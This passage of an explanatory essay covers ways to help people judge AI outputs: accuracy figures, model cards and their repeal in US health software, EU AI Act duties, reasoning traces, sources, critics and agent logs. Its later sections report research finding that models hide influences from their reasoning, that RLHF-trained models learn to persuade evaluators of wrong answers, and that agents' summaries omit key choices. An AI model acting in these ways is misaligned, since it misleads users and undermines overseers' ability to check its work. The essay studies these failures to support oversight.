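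The researchers attribute the difference to the intuitions people already had about the likely outcome, which features should matter and the model's limitations. For instance, someone who expects education to affect income may find a highlighted degree convincing whether or not the model's prediction is right. If the display includes a similar person with a very different income, that gives the user a concrete reason to doubt the prediction.

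## Telling users how well the model works in general

Some errors only become visible across many cases. A physician who sees three false sepsis warnings about patients in their third week on the ward may dismiss them as bad luck. A developer who tests the model on 10,000 past patients can find out whether it does worse on long stays and tell physicians before they meet such a patient. It is hard to pick the right figures and present them in a form users can apply to the case in front of them.

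### What an average leaves out

The simplest figure is accuracy, the share of cases the model gets right. It is close to useless for rare conditions. Suppose 50 of 1,000 patients have sepsis. A model that never gives a warning classifies 950 patients correctly, or 95%. A model that catches 40 of the 50 but gives 160 false warnings classifies 830 correctly, or 83%, even though only the second model can help anyone.

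A physician would learn more from knowing that the second model catches 80% of sepsis cases and that 20% of its warnings are correct (40 of 200). The 20% depends on how common sepsis is. At a hospital where 100 of 1,000 patients have it, the same model would catch 80 of them and give about 152 false warnings, so about 35% of its warnings would be correct. This is one reason a vendor's figure from one hospital may not hold at another.

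Averages also depend on the mix of patients. In the thousand cases above, the physician alone is right 700 times and the model 800 times. Suppose 700 of the patients have just arrived in the emergency department and the other 300 have been in hospital for some time.

| | Cases | Physician right | Model right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **New arrivals** | 700 | 460 (66%) | 602 (86%) |
| **Long stays** | 300 | 240 (80%) | 198 (66%) |
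| **Total** | 1,000 | 700 (70%) | 800 (80%) |

A physician who knows this breakdown can follow the model for new arrivals and her own judgement for long stays, and be right 842 times instead of 800. At a hospital with 300 new arrivals and 700 long stays, the same model would be right about 720 patients, and the same physician on her own would be right about 757. A physician who trusted the 80% figure and always followed the model would do worse there than without it.

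A developer who checks a few obvious groups can still miss one for which the model works poorly. In this invented example, each of the four cells holds 250 patients.

| Model's accuracy | Women | Men | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Under 65** | 70% | 90% | 80% |
| **65 and over** | 90% | 70% | 80% |
| **All ages** | 80% | 80% | 80% |

The model looks equally good for women and men, and for younger and older patients, but it is much worse for younger women and older men.

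Dividing test patients into smaller groups soon leaves too few in each to measure accuracy precisely. If the model is right about 21 of 30 patients in a group, its true accuracy there could plausibly be anywhere from 52% to 83%. Ten yes-or-no traits define 1,024 groups, so even 10,000 test patients would average only about ten per group. The developer therefore has to choose which groups to test. A group missing from the training data, such as children, will usually be missing from the test data too.

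### Stated accuracy

People respond to a model's stated accuracy. In *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019) asked people to predict whether speed daters would want to see their date again. People made a prediction, saw a model's prediction and could then change their own. The researchers varied the accuracy they stated for the model. Halfway through, people also learned how well the model had done so far.

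A higher stated accuracy made people switch to the model's answer more often and report more trust in it. The effect shrank once they had seen the model's results, and its size depended on those results.

Users can reasonably learn from their own experience with a model, but 20 cases are a small sample. If a model is right 80% of the time, about 9% of users will see it get 13 or fewer of their first 20 cases right and will think it mediocre. About 7% will see it get at least 19 right and will think it nearly perfect. An accuracy figure from thousands of cases is a better guide for both groups, provided those cases resemble their own.

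Even the right overall performance figure only changes how much a user trusts the model in general. To tell the model's right answers from its wrong ones, the user needs to know which kinds of cases it gets wrong.

### Describing where the model fails

In *Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior*, Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023) tested the remedy of giving people short statements about how an AI performed on particular kinds of cases. The 225 participants worked on three tasks: spotting fake reviews, classifying satellite images and identifying birds.

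The descriptions could make people more accurate by helping them notice the AI's failures and by leading them to rely on it more where it was more accurate. This is promising because most of the attributions in earlier experiments had pushed people towards the model's answer whether it was right or wrong. But the three tasks averaged only 75 participants each, and the researchers already knew where the AI failed. A hospital's developers may not know this, and describing the wrong weakness would lead physicians to focus on the wrong patients.

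A description also has to name something the user can see. A physician can tell which patients "less accurate for patients who have been in hospital for more than a week" applies to, but can't do the same for "less accurate when the embedding lies far from the training data" unless the program identifies those patients and marks them.

Mozannar, Lee and colleagues automated the search for such descriptions and then trained people to use them (*Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, 2023).

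1. The program starts with past cases for which it has the right answer, the AI's answer and an estimate of when people rely on the AI.
2. It represents each case as an embedding and looks for neighbourhoods where people rely on the AI too much or too little.
3. A language model describes each neighbourhood in words, such as "highway at night". The program looks for cases that the description wrongly includes or leaves out, and the language model revises it.
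4. Users practise on examples from each neighbourhood. After each answer they get feedback, including how well the AI does on cases of that kind.

In one test, people looked for traffic lights in blurred photographs of roads. Training improved their accuracy with the AI by about 5% and did not slow them down. In another, people answered multiple-choice questions with help from ChatGPT, and training had no clear benefit. The researchers suggest that ChatGPT's explanations already gave people an idea of when to trust its answers. People who received recommendations about when to rely on the AI, but no training, did worse and took longer.

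That last result casts doubt on solving the problem with a line of on-screen text, although Cabrera and colleagues' descriptions were also text and did help. Perhaps they helped because they gave people a fact to combine with their own judgement, whereas the recommendations told people what to do. The tasks also differed, so this explanation is only a guess.

User training also goes out of date. Suppose physicians have learned to distrust the sepsis model on long stays, and its developers release a version that is right about 85% of those patients but only 75% of new arrivals. Physicians who rely on their old training will now overrule the model on the patients for whom it is more accurate. *Updates in Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) showed that an update can make a model more accurate but its users' decisions worse, if the new errors occur in cases where users had learned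 to trust it. Developers therefore need to tell users where the model has become more or less accurate, as well as how accurate it is overall.

### Model cards

*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell et al., 2018) proposed a standard document for this kind of information, called a model card, with nine sections. The first two identify the model and say what it is for. The third lists "factors", things that might change the model's performance, such as a person's age or the type of camera. The next four give the performance measures, the test data, the training data, and the results for each factor and for combinations of factors. The last two cover ethical questions and any remaining warnings or advice.

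"Model Cards for Model Reporting" includes an example card for a program that detects smiles in photographs. The card's results by age and sex show that when the program labels an older man as smiling, it is wrong much more often than for other groups. The program also misses smiles more often for men as a whole. A single figure for all men would not have revealed the problem with older men.

Mitchell and colleagues wrote for a wide audience that included developers, policymakers and potential users comparing models. *"Model Cards for Model Reporting" in 2024* (2024) cites a concern that model cards suit practitioners and regulators better than the people affected by a model's outputs. A physician seeing a patient would also find one hard to use, because she would have to open the document, find the row for long stays and remember it when the next alert arrives.

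Developers also tend to leave out the parts she would need. *Aspirations and Practice of Model Documentation* (2022) found a large gap between the proposal and the cards people wrote. *What's documented in AI?* (2024) analysed about 32,000 cards on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models. Developers filled in the section on training most consistently and most often skipped limitations, evaluation and environmental impact.

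The same researchers wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had sparse ones or none, and the models' weekly downloads then rose moderately. This suggests that cards influence the people who choose models, but download counts don't show whether cards influence the people who later act on the outputs.

### An American requirement and its repeal

The largest trial of model cards so far, in American health-record software, is about to end. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), runs the certification programme for this software. Medicare's payment rules give hospitals a strong reason to buy certified products.

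ONC's HTI-1 rule, finalised in late 2023 and published in January 2024, required certified software to support a list of "source attributes", or background facts, for each decision-support tool. Evidence-based tools, such as an alert that follows a published guideline, had 13 attributes. Four covered the tool's citation, developer, funding and date, and the other nine covered whether the tool used patient data such as race, age or social circumstances. Predictive tools had 31, because their users have no published guideline to look up.

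The 31 attributes included the intended patients and users, known risks, unsuitable settings, the criteria for including patients in the training data, and measures of accuracy and fairness. Developers also had to describe any validation on outside data or state that this information was unavailable. According to HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024), users had to be able to see a plain-language description directly, by drilling down or by following a link. A vendor could therefore comply even if the card was a click or more away from the alert.

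The requirement applied from 1 January 2025. ONC's *DSI Benefits for Clinicians* (2024) encouraged clinicians to use it by asking their leadership and software developers to "show me the source attributes!" The innovation institute at Duke University had influenced the rule with an earlier one-page label for its Sepsis Watch model. The institute's *‘Model Facts’ v2 label for HTI-1 compliance* describes a new version of the label with the required items.

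A year later the government proposed to drop the requirement. Healthcare Dive quotes two reasons from the proposed rule, which HHS published on 29 December 2025. HHS had "no publicly available evidence" that the requirement had improved patient care, for instance by leading hospitals to remove deficient algorithms or test them on local data. It also thought that transparency about how developers built and tested a model might not bring the savings and benefits it had expected.

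HHS was right that nobody had shown a benefit, but this first reason is weaker than it sounds because there had been little chance to look for one. The requirement had been in force for less than twelve months, and a hospital that decided not to buy a model after reading its card would have left no public record of that decision.

ONC published the final rule, HTI-5, on 28 October 2026. From 28 December, it removes both lists of attributes, the requirement that users be able to see and modify them, and the developers' duty to manage the risks of predictive tools. ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026) states that the rule's general purpose is to reduce the burden on software developers and promote innovation. HHS expects the whole rule, which also removes many unrelated requirements, to save about $1.55 billion.

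The National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification* reports ONC's reasoning about the cards, which was that developers said most clinical users did not engage with the information. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), a blog essay critical of the repeal, lists two further reasons: that compliance costs discouraged investment, and that the safety of algorithms is a matter for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and for the federal rule against discrimination in health care.

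The developers' account is believable, because clinicians who used TREWS had too little time even to explore the feature information on the alert's own page. But the developers were the companies paying for the cards, so records of how often clinicians opened the cards would be better evidence than the companies' impressions. Low use could mean that the cards contained nothing useful, or that they contained one useful sentence that was too hard to find among 31 items, behind a link, on a busy ward.

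HHS received more than 6,400 comments on the proposal as a whole. The American Hospital Association asked for the decision-support requirement to stay unchanged, according to TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule*. The California Attorney General's Office (2026) compared the cards to nutrition labels. Hospitals and clinicians objected that without standard disclosures they would have to vet AI themselves, The Legal 500's *HTI-5 Promotes Deregulatory Certification Actions, Leaves Information Blocking Rules Untouched* (2026) reports.

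Nonalgorithmic notes that some commenters named the hospital's governance, procurement and safety teams as the cards' real audience. Of the objections, this one bears most directly on ONC's reasoning, because if the commenters were right, counting how many clinicians opened the cards measures the wrong thing. A committee might read a card once, before the hospital buys a model, and its decision could benefit every patient on the ward.

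ONC's replies dealt mainly with cost. Commenters had warned that the rule as a whole would move work from developers to hospitals and that vendors might start charging extra for features the programme used to require. ONC answered that customers probably pay for these features already and that a separate charge would let them see the price, according to The Legal 500's *ONC’s HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026). Developers may keep features that certification no longer requires, and ONC may return to the oversight of AI in its next rule, HTI-6.

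A separate price helps a hospital that knows what to ask for and has the bargaining power to get it. A large academic hospital can write the 31 items into its contract, as Nonalgorithmic recommends, and employ people to read the answers. A small rural hospital may get whatever the vendor offers, and will also have more trouble comparing two vendors' models without a common format. Nonalgorithmic argues against leaving safety to the FDA because many of these tools fall outside the agency's review of medical devices.

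None of this shows that the cards improved physicians' decisions. The experiments on failure descriptions support giving users a few relevant facts they can apply to a case, which HTI-1 never required. A hospital committee could have used the cards to write such facts. For example, if a card showed that the model performed poorly on long stays, the committee could have added a note to the alert for those patients. After December, the committee will need to get the figures from the vendor by contract or measure them itself.

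### What European law will require

The European Union has kept its information duties but postponed them. Article 13 of the AI Act covers "high-risk" systems, such as programs that assess people's creditworthiness or triage emergency patients. Providers must give instructions for use to deployers, the organisations that use these systems. Much of the required content overlaps with HTI-1.

| Information | HTI-1, predictive tools | AI Act, Article 13 |
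|---|---|---|
| Intended purpose | Yes | Yes |
| Accuracy | Yes, with outside validation if available | Yes, with the metrics and known circumstances that affect it |
| Known risks and limits | Yes | Yes |
| Results by group | Measures of fairness | When appropriate |
| Training data | Yes | When appropriate |
| Help with explaining outputs | No | Where the system can provide it |
| Who must be able to see it | Users of the software | The deployer |

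A bank could therefore receive a full set of instructions that its loan officers never read. Article 14 partly addresses this problem by requiring providers to design each high-risk system so that the people overseeing it can understand what it can and cannot do, interpret its output correctly, and disregard or override that output. Those people must also be able to stay aware of "automation bias", the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

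Article 14 describes what the overseer should be able to do and lets the provider choose how to achieve it, for example through training, warnings on particular cases or a better display of the output. This approach is more flexible than a list of 31 items and closer to what a loan officer needs, but compliance is harder to check. An inspector can see at once whether an accuracy figure is missing, but someone has to test loan officers to find out whether they can recognise a bad recommendation.

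The duties were due to apply from August 2026. An amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026 moved the date to 2 December 2027 for systems the Act lists by use, such as credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). So for about a year after the American requirement ends, neither it nor the EU duties will apply.

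### Is a good record enough?

Some researchers, including London (2019) in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*, think a thorough record of a model's performance makes explanations of single outputs unnecessary. Doctors prescribed aspirin for most of a century before anyone knew how it worked, and they still prescribe lithium for bipolar disorder without being sure why it helps. Evidence that these drugs work justifies prescribing them. Many other treatments had convincing explanations but turned out to be useless or harmful. London argues that when knowledge of causes is this incomplete, verifying that a method gives accurate results can matter more than explaining how it produces them.

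*The False Hope of Current Approaches to Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam, 2021) argues that current methods of explaining a model's outputs cannot reliably show whether a particular output is right. A physician who relies on them may therefore be reassured without good reason. The paper recommends thorough validation, both inside and outside the hospital where a model was developed. The experiments with heatmaps and bar charts mostly support the paper's argument.

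The strongest reply is that the same fault can give a model an excellent record and make it dangerous. Suppose the pneumonia model predicts that 100 asthmatic patients will survive, and 95 do because they received intensive care. A table of results by subgroup would show 95% accuracy for asthma, perhaps the highest figure on the card. If physicians trusted the prediction and kept asthmatic patients out of intensive care, many more might die. A physician who sees that asthma lowered the risk score, and who knows how her hospital treats asthma, might notice the problem before anyone is harmed.

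London's comparison with drugs suggests judging a model by what happens to patients when physicians act on its advice. Doctors trust aspirin because of what happens to people who take it. A trial that measured patient outcomes could detect the harm to asthmatic patients, which a test on past records cannot. HTI-1 had an item for studies of a tool's effect on outcomes. But a trial needs enough asthmatic patients to reveal the difference, and some of them would be harmed during it. Aspirin tablets are also the same in every hospital and every year, whereas developers update models, and version 2 of the Epic Sepsis Model gave correct warnings at twice the rate in one health system as in another.

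A record also cannot show that one patient's data is wrong. If a nurse types a lactate level of 12 instead of 1.2, the model will report a high risk, however accurate it was on 100,000 other patients. A physician who sees "lactate 12" beside the warning may quickly catch the mistake, which is a reason to show her the measurements that went into the score. She doesn't need to know how the model weighted them, so defenders of the record could accept such a display and still doubt explanations.

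That leaves disagreement about faults like the one with asthma, where the data are correct but the model misuses them. A readable model or an accurate attribution can reveal faults that a record doesn't show, but only to someone who knows what to look for. A hospital's review committee could do this instead of the physician at the bedside, examining the model before anyone uses it on patients and then passing on a single warning about asthma.

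## Showing reasoning, sources and criticism for language-model answers

A hospital committee can test a sepsis model on thousands of past patients because every output is the same kind of number. A language model's answers are harder to test in advance because people ask about unrelated subjects, such as drug interactions and tax rules, and get several paragraphs of text in reply. If an answer contained 20 separate claims, each with an independent 95% chance of being right, it would have only about a 36% chance of being free of mistakes. Users therefore often have to decide which parts of an answer to accept.

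A language model can also write diagnostic information. A user might see the reasoning the model wrote before its answer, links to web pages, or another model's objections. These are easier to read than a chart of feature attributions, but models generate reasoning and objections the same way they generate answers, and can make the same mistakes in them.

### Where a reasoning trace comes from

A reasoning trace is the intermediate text that many language models write before the final answer. Each token can depend on all the text before it, so a model that has written "3 × 60 = 180" can use the 180 in its next line. Developers commonly train models to write traces by rewarding correct final answers. This encourages text that leads to correct answers, but it doesn't require the text to describe how the model reached them.

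*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes two routes from a question to an answer. In one, the question shapes the reasoning trace, which shapes the answer. In the other, the model takes the answer directly from the question, which is still in its input when it writes the final answer. The trace may then look sensible even though it did not produce the answer, and a reader cannot tell from the text which route the model took.

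### Whether models mention what influenced them

Researchers can test for one kind of shortcut by adding a hint to a question. They ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a line stating that a Stanford professor believes the answer is B. If the model switches to B, the hint probably influenced it, and the researchers check whether its reasoning trace mentions the hint.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the best-known tests of this kind in 2025. The tests used six kinds of hint, including an expert's opinion, a claim that the model had chosen the same answer before, and an answer key in the question's data. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints that had influenced it only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39%. The traces that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it. Anthropic also studied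 training that rewarded models for using hints. The models used hints more, but mentioned them less than 2% of the time.

Young repeated the test on 12 openly available models with 498 questions. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases, and 69.7% of the traces in those cases included an acknowledgement of the hint. This rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and was not consistently higher for larger models. It also varied by type of hint, at 79.4% for hints presented as coming from unauthorised access to the answer key, 53.9% for professors' opinions, and 35.5% for claims about the model's own earlier answer.

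These rates are higher than Anthropic's, but this doesn't show that models have improved, because the same model, DeepSeek-R1, scored 39% in Anthropic's test, 74.8% in Young's and 59% in Chua and Evans's (2025), *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*. Young's hints were more explicit, and the scoring accepted a broader range of acknowledgements. A second scoring method raised Young's overall figure from 69.7% to 82.6%. The rates are therefore more useful for comparing models within one test than for telling a user how far to trust a trace. In Chua and Evans's test, for example, DeepSeek-R1 described the hint's influence 59% of the time, compared with 7% for a DeepSeek model without special training in reasoning.

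A physician might tell a chatbot that she suspects pneumonia and ask for its opinion. The model may agree because she suggested it, yet give only medical reasons in its reasoning trace. She can check for this by asking again in a new conversation without mentioning her suspicion.

In one experiment in *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026), telling models to disclose any hints nearly eliminated hidden influence, but their accuracy fell from 43.6% to 27.7% and their susceptibility to hints rose from 29.5% to 53.2%. The instruction may have drawn the models' attention to the hints.

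Tests with planted hints can also detect only the influences that researchers thought to plant. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) instead looks for mismatches between reasoning and behaviour on ordinary questions. For example, a model might answer "yes" both when asked whether one river is longer than another and when asked the reverse, with a different justification each time. At least one justification must be wrong, and neither mentions the model's preference for "yes". Models trained to reason generally did better on these tests, but their traces still did not always match their behaviour.

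### Which steps mattered

Even when a trace does shape the answer, a reader may misjudge which parts were important. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured each step by having a model finish its reasoning 50 times from just before the step and 50 times from just after it. The effect of the step is

*P*(original answer | text including the step) − *P*(original answer | text before the step).

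In one geometry problem, the model twice wrote that it might have made an error. The first remark had no effect, but the second led the model to find a wrong sign in a point's position, and the probability of reaching the final answer rose from about 52% to about 94%. The two remarks look almost equally important to a reader. Language models that tried to pick out the influential steps from the text did better than a simple baseline but still missed much of what the measurements showed.

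Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, gave people a similar task. The researchers removed one sentence from a trace and checked whether this changed what the model wrote at a later point. Eighty people each answered 50 questions about which of four sentences had such an effect. They were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% expected from guessing.

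One of the traces, about a runner's training, contains the sentence "Each sprint is 60 meters." Most readers would connect this to an earlier sentence that gives the length of a sprint. Removing that earlier sentence made no difference, presumably because the question also gives the length, but removing "Hmm, let me break this down step by step" changed what the model wrote. A user who wants to know how far the runner goes in a week can check the answer without knowing which sentence prompted which, by multiplying three sprints by three days by 60 metres.

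### Reading a trace to check the answer

A trace can therefore be useful as an argument even if it is a poor record of the model's calculation, provided the user can check its steps without too much effort. Many users never see the full argument. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) reports that DeepSeek-R1 provides the whole trace, while OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show what seems to be a summary. A summary is quicker to read, but it can leave out the step that contains the mistake.

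Final answers leave out even more than the reasoning traces do. Young searched for keywords about the hint, a looser test than the one above, and found them in about 87.5% of the traces but only 28.6% of the final answers. For OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero, so a user who saw only that model's answers would have had no sign that a hint was involved.

In the user studies reported in *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025), people found DeepSeek-R1's raw traces more demanding and frustrating than summaries or explanations written afterwards.

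Palod and colleagues tested whether any of these displays helped people judge answers they could not easily check themselves. They gave high-school graduates difficult problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam, with DeepSeek-R1's answers. Each person judged eight answers, four of which were wrong. There were five groups of 25 people.

| Shown with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Difference |
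|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 points |
| Full trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 points |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 points |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 points |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 points |

Palod and colleagues conclude that traces persuade people whether or not the answer is right, but their figures only weakly support this. People who saw the full trace accepted about 15 percentage points more of the right answers than people who saw nothing, and no more of the wrong ones. They distinguished right answers from wrong ones about as well as people who saw arguments on both sides, but still accepted more than half of the wrong answers. Each percentage in the table comes from about 100 judgments, so differences of seven or eight points could be due to chance.

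People were poor judges of which displays helped them. They rated the one-sided argument the most helpful for understanding how the model had reached its answer, although a different model had written it afterwards. People accepted 86.7% of the answers when they rated a trace helpful and 35.6% when they rated it unhelpful, but they judged a smaller share correctly when they rated it helpful (55.8%, compared with 66.7%).

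In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) found a similar mismatch when they varied the layout of the reasoning. They had OpenAI's GPT-5 solve short problems in six formats, then put a single error into some of the solutions. Fifty people looked for errors and said which format they preferred. Four of the formats show this mismatch.

| Format | Preferred overall | Found the error | Saw an error in a correct solution |
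|---|---|---|---|
| Plain steps | 22% | 95.5% | 7.7% |
| Plan, then solution | 26% | 57.1% | 19.2% |
| Series of smaller problems | 22% | 90.5% | 20.8% |
| General template, then solution | 14% | 52.2% | 17.4% |

Plain steps did best on both tests, although slightly more people preferred a plan. Each person judged each format for errors only once, so the last two columns together are based on at most 50 judgments, and the smaller differences may be due to chance. The solutions also averaged about four steps, and a reader who can find a mistake in a solution that short may not find one among hundreds of steps.

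People are much worse at noticing a missing step in a model's reasoning than a contradiction or an invented detail. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, showed 800 people one case each: a picture, a description of a moral situation, and a model's judgment with its reasoning. Participants then said whether the reasoning contained an error. They reported one in 69.0% of cases where the reasoning contradicted itself and 66.3% where it contained an invented detail, but only 39.4% where it skipped an important step. They also reported errors in 15.5% of cases where the reasoning was sound, so the 39.4% includes some false alarms. Confident wording made people less likely to report an error.

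Omissions were also the most common fault the researchers found in model reasoning that had not been tampered with. People may notice a missing step more easily in arithmetic than in a moral argument, where readers can disagree about which considerations are essential. But omissions are likely to be hard to notice wherever an answer depends on something the model never considered, such as a patient's allergy.

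### Sources

A source lets the user check a claim against something the model did not write. A program can search the web first, put the passages it finds into the model's input, and have the model write an answer with links. It can also search for matching pages after the model has written the answer. In both cases, the linked page may not exist, may be about something else, or may cover the subject without supporting the claim. Clicking the link shows whether the page exists, but the user has to read it to find out whether it supports the claim.

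Suppose an answer contains ten claims, eight of them have a link, and six of those links support their claims. Then 75% of the links are good, but only 60% of the claims are supported. A developer has to measure both percentages, because a chatbot that attached a link only to its safest claim could score 100% on the first and still leave most of its claims unsupported.

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) cite an evaluation of popular AI search engines that often found inaccurate sources and unsupported statements, and a case study in which ChatGPT invented medical references. They then ran an experiment with good sources, in which 308 people each answered eight difficult factual questions with help from a fictional chatbot called Theta. Theta was wrong half the time, and its answers came with an explanation, three links, both or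 neither.

| Shown with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | People's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Links | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

People accepted wrong answers especially often because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong by themselves. Explanations made people accept more answers, both right and wrong, while links made them accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones.

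Links alone gave the best accuracy only because Theta was wrong so often. If people kept accepting right answers and wrong answers as often as they did with Theta, links with an explanation would give better accuracy than links alone for any chatbot that was right more than about 57% of the time. With a chatbot that was right 90% of the time, people would be right about 74% of the time with links and an explanation, and 69% with links alone. They would be right 90% of the time if they accepted every answer, so none of these displays would produce complementary performance.

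Of the 308 people, 189 never clicked a link, and people clicked at least one in about a quarter of the cases where links were available. When Theta was wrong, those who clicked gave the right answer 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who did not, but they may have been more careful anyway. Most of those who clicked still gave the wrong answer, although the linked pages were real and mostly accurate. In an earlier study by the same researchers, 16 people thought aloud while using ChatGPT, and the rate of clicking was 63.8%, possibly because people check more when someone is watching.

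The links helped partly because they did not support Theta's wrong answers. Forty-five participants commented that they had rejected an answer because it conflicted with its sources. If a chatbot had copied its mistake from a web page and linked to that page, the link would have supported the wrong answer.

A contradiction within an answer can also alert the reader to an error. Three of Theta's 12 wrong explanations contained one. Asked whether more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil, Theta answered yes, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which is about half. People still accepted 69.7% of the wrong answers with contradictory explanations, compared with 83.3% of those with consistent ones. The researchers did not assign the contradictions at random, so some of this difference may come from the three questions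 rather than the contradictions.

*Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) compared a model's explanations with passages from a search engine by asking 80 people to judge whether claims were true. The explanations could help, but people relied on them too much when the explanations were wrong. Si and colleagues conclude that explanations may not be a reliable substitute for reading the passages, especially when a mistake would have serious consequences. Users who read the passages make the same extra effort as Kim and colleagues' participants who opened the links.

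A display can reduce this effort by putting the evidence next to each claim. *PaperTrail* (2026) describes such a display for answers about scholarly papers. In its study, 26 participants trusted the language model less with this display than with an ordinary one, but they relied on the model's answers about as much. Some edited the answers very little because they were short of time. Showing users that a claim lacks support doesn't help much if they have no time to replace it.

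### Criticism

A model's explanation usually supports its answer, but a designer can also show the user reasons to doubt the answer. In the simplest version, the program prompts a second model to find faults in the answer, given the question, and shows the user its objections. In a debate, two models generate arguments for different answers, sometimes over several rounds, and a person reads both sides and decides. Both methods assume that people find it easier to judge a specific objection than to find the fault themselves. For the answer about Brazil, an objection could be that 213 million is about half of 430 million, which a reader can confirm in seconds.

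Other objections are harder to judge, and a model told to find faults may object to a right answer. Suppose 800 of 1,000 answers are right, and the critic objects to 150 of the 200 wrong answers and 160 of the right ones. An answer with an objection has a 48% chance of being wrong, compared with 7% for one without. The user can concentrate on 310 answers instead of 1,000. But if she rejects all 310, she loses 160 right answers, so the objections have to be clear enough for her to tell which answers are wrong.

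A second model may also miss the same faults that the user misses. When Park and colleagues gave models the same task as their human participants, the models were good at catching contradictions and invented details but much less reliable at noticing omissions.

In Palod and colleagues' experiment, a single model wrote arguments for and against an answer, as in a one-round debate. People who read both sides accepted 46.9% of the wrong answers, the lowest share in any group, but they also accepted fewer right answers than people who saw the full trace. The better display therefore depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. A wrong drug dose may be so dangerous that a physician should tolerate some extra doubt about correct doses.

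The effect also seemed to depend on what people knew. Among those who thought they could solve a problem given more time, accuracy was 64.0% with arguments on both sides and 47.4% with the answer alone. Among those who said they already knew the answer, it was 61.5% with both arguments and 80.0% with the answer alone. A well-written argument for the wrong side may have led some of them to abandon what they knew. These figures are rough because the researchers had only about 200 judgments per condition, divided among three levels of knowledge.

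Argument becomes less useful as a check if models learn to win approval instead of being right. Developers often train language models on human ratings, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). If raters approve of a wrong answer because it is persuasive, the training makes similar answers more likely. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) tested this on questions and programming tasks with known solutions, and found that models trained this way learned to persuade evaluators that wrong answers were right.

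For comparison, the researchers trained models with a reward that depended only on real correctness. A program, for example, had to pass all its tests. The models became more accurate, but human approval rose only slightly or fell. On the question-answering task, their explanations were often unconvincing, and evaluators tended to choose "unsure". Training for correctness alone can therefore leave users unable to recognise right answers. Training for approval alone can make wrong answers harder to recognise, and this problem could recur if a developer trains a critic on users' ratings of its objections, because users may reward objections that merely sound clever.

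Persuasive explanations do not necessarily improve decisions about simpler predictions either. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), people judged cases from census and student records after being shown an AI's prediction. Adding written explanations changed how often they followed the prediction but made no detectable difference to their accuracy. They followed it less often with the most persuasive explanations than with milder ones, perhaps because the strongest wording made them suspicious.

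### What an agent is doing

An agent is a language model connected to software that lets it take actions such as editing files, running programs or filling in web forms. A user can ignore a wrong answer, but she may not be able to recover a file the agent has deleted. Designers therefore display information to users before, during and after the agent's work.

| Display | What the user can check | How it can fail |
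|---|---|---|
| Plan | Whether the agent is attempting the right task | The agent may depart from it |
| Log of actions | What the agent did at each step | It may be long and hard to interpret |
| Written summary | The main results | It may leave out an important choice |
| Approval request | Whether to allow the next action | Users may approve without reading |

A log resembles MYCIN's rule trace because ordinary software can record each command as the agent runs it. Unlike a reasoning trace, it doesn't depend on what the model writes about itself. But it shares the weakness of the Digitalis Advisor's trace, in which record-keeping steps hid the one fact the physician needed. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) describes three user studies of an agent that operates a computer. Participants who saw a long display of steps and summaries missed small errors that greatly affected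 the result.

A short summary is easier to read but gives the model more chances to leave something out. Suppose a user asks an agent to remove duplicate customers from a database, and the agent treats records with the same name and birthday as the same person. Its summary might correctly report that it removed 40 duplicates without mentioning that rule. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) presents a test for programs that search an agent's log for important assumptions and departures from instructions that the agent did not bring to the user's attention. The programs must also point to the evidence in the log. With such a program, the user could check a few doubtful choices instead of hundreds of steps.

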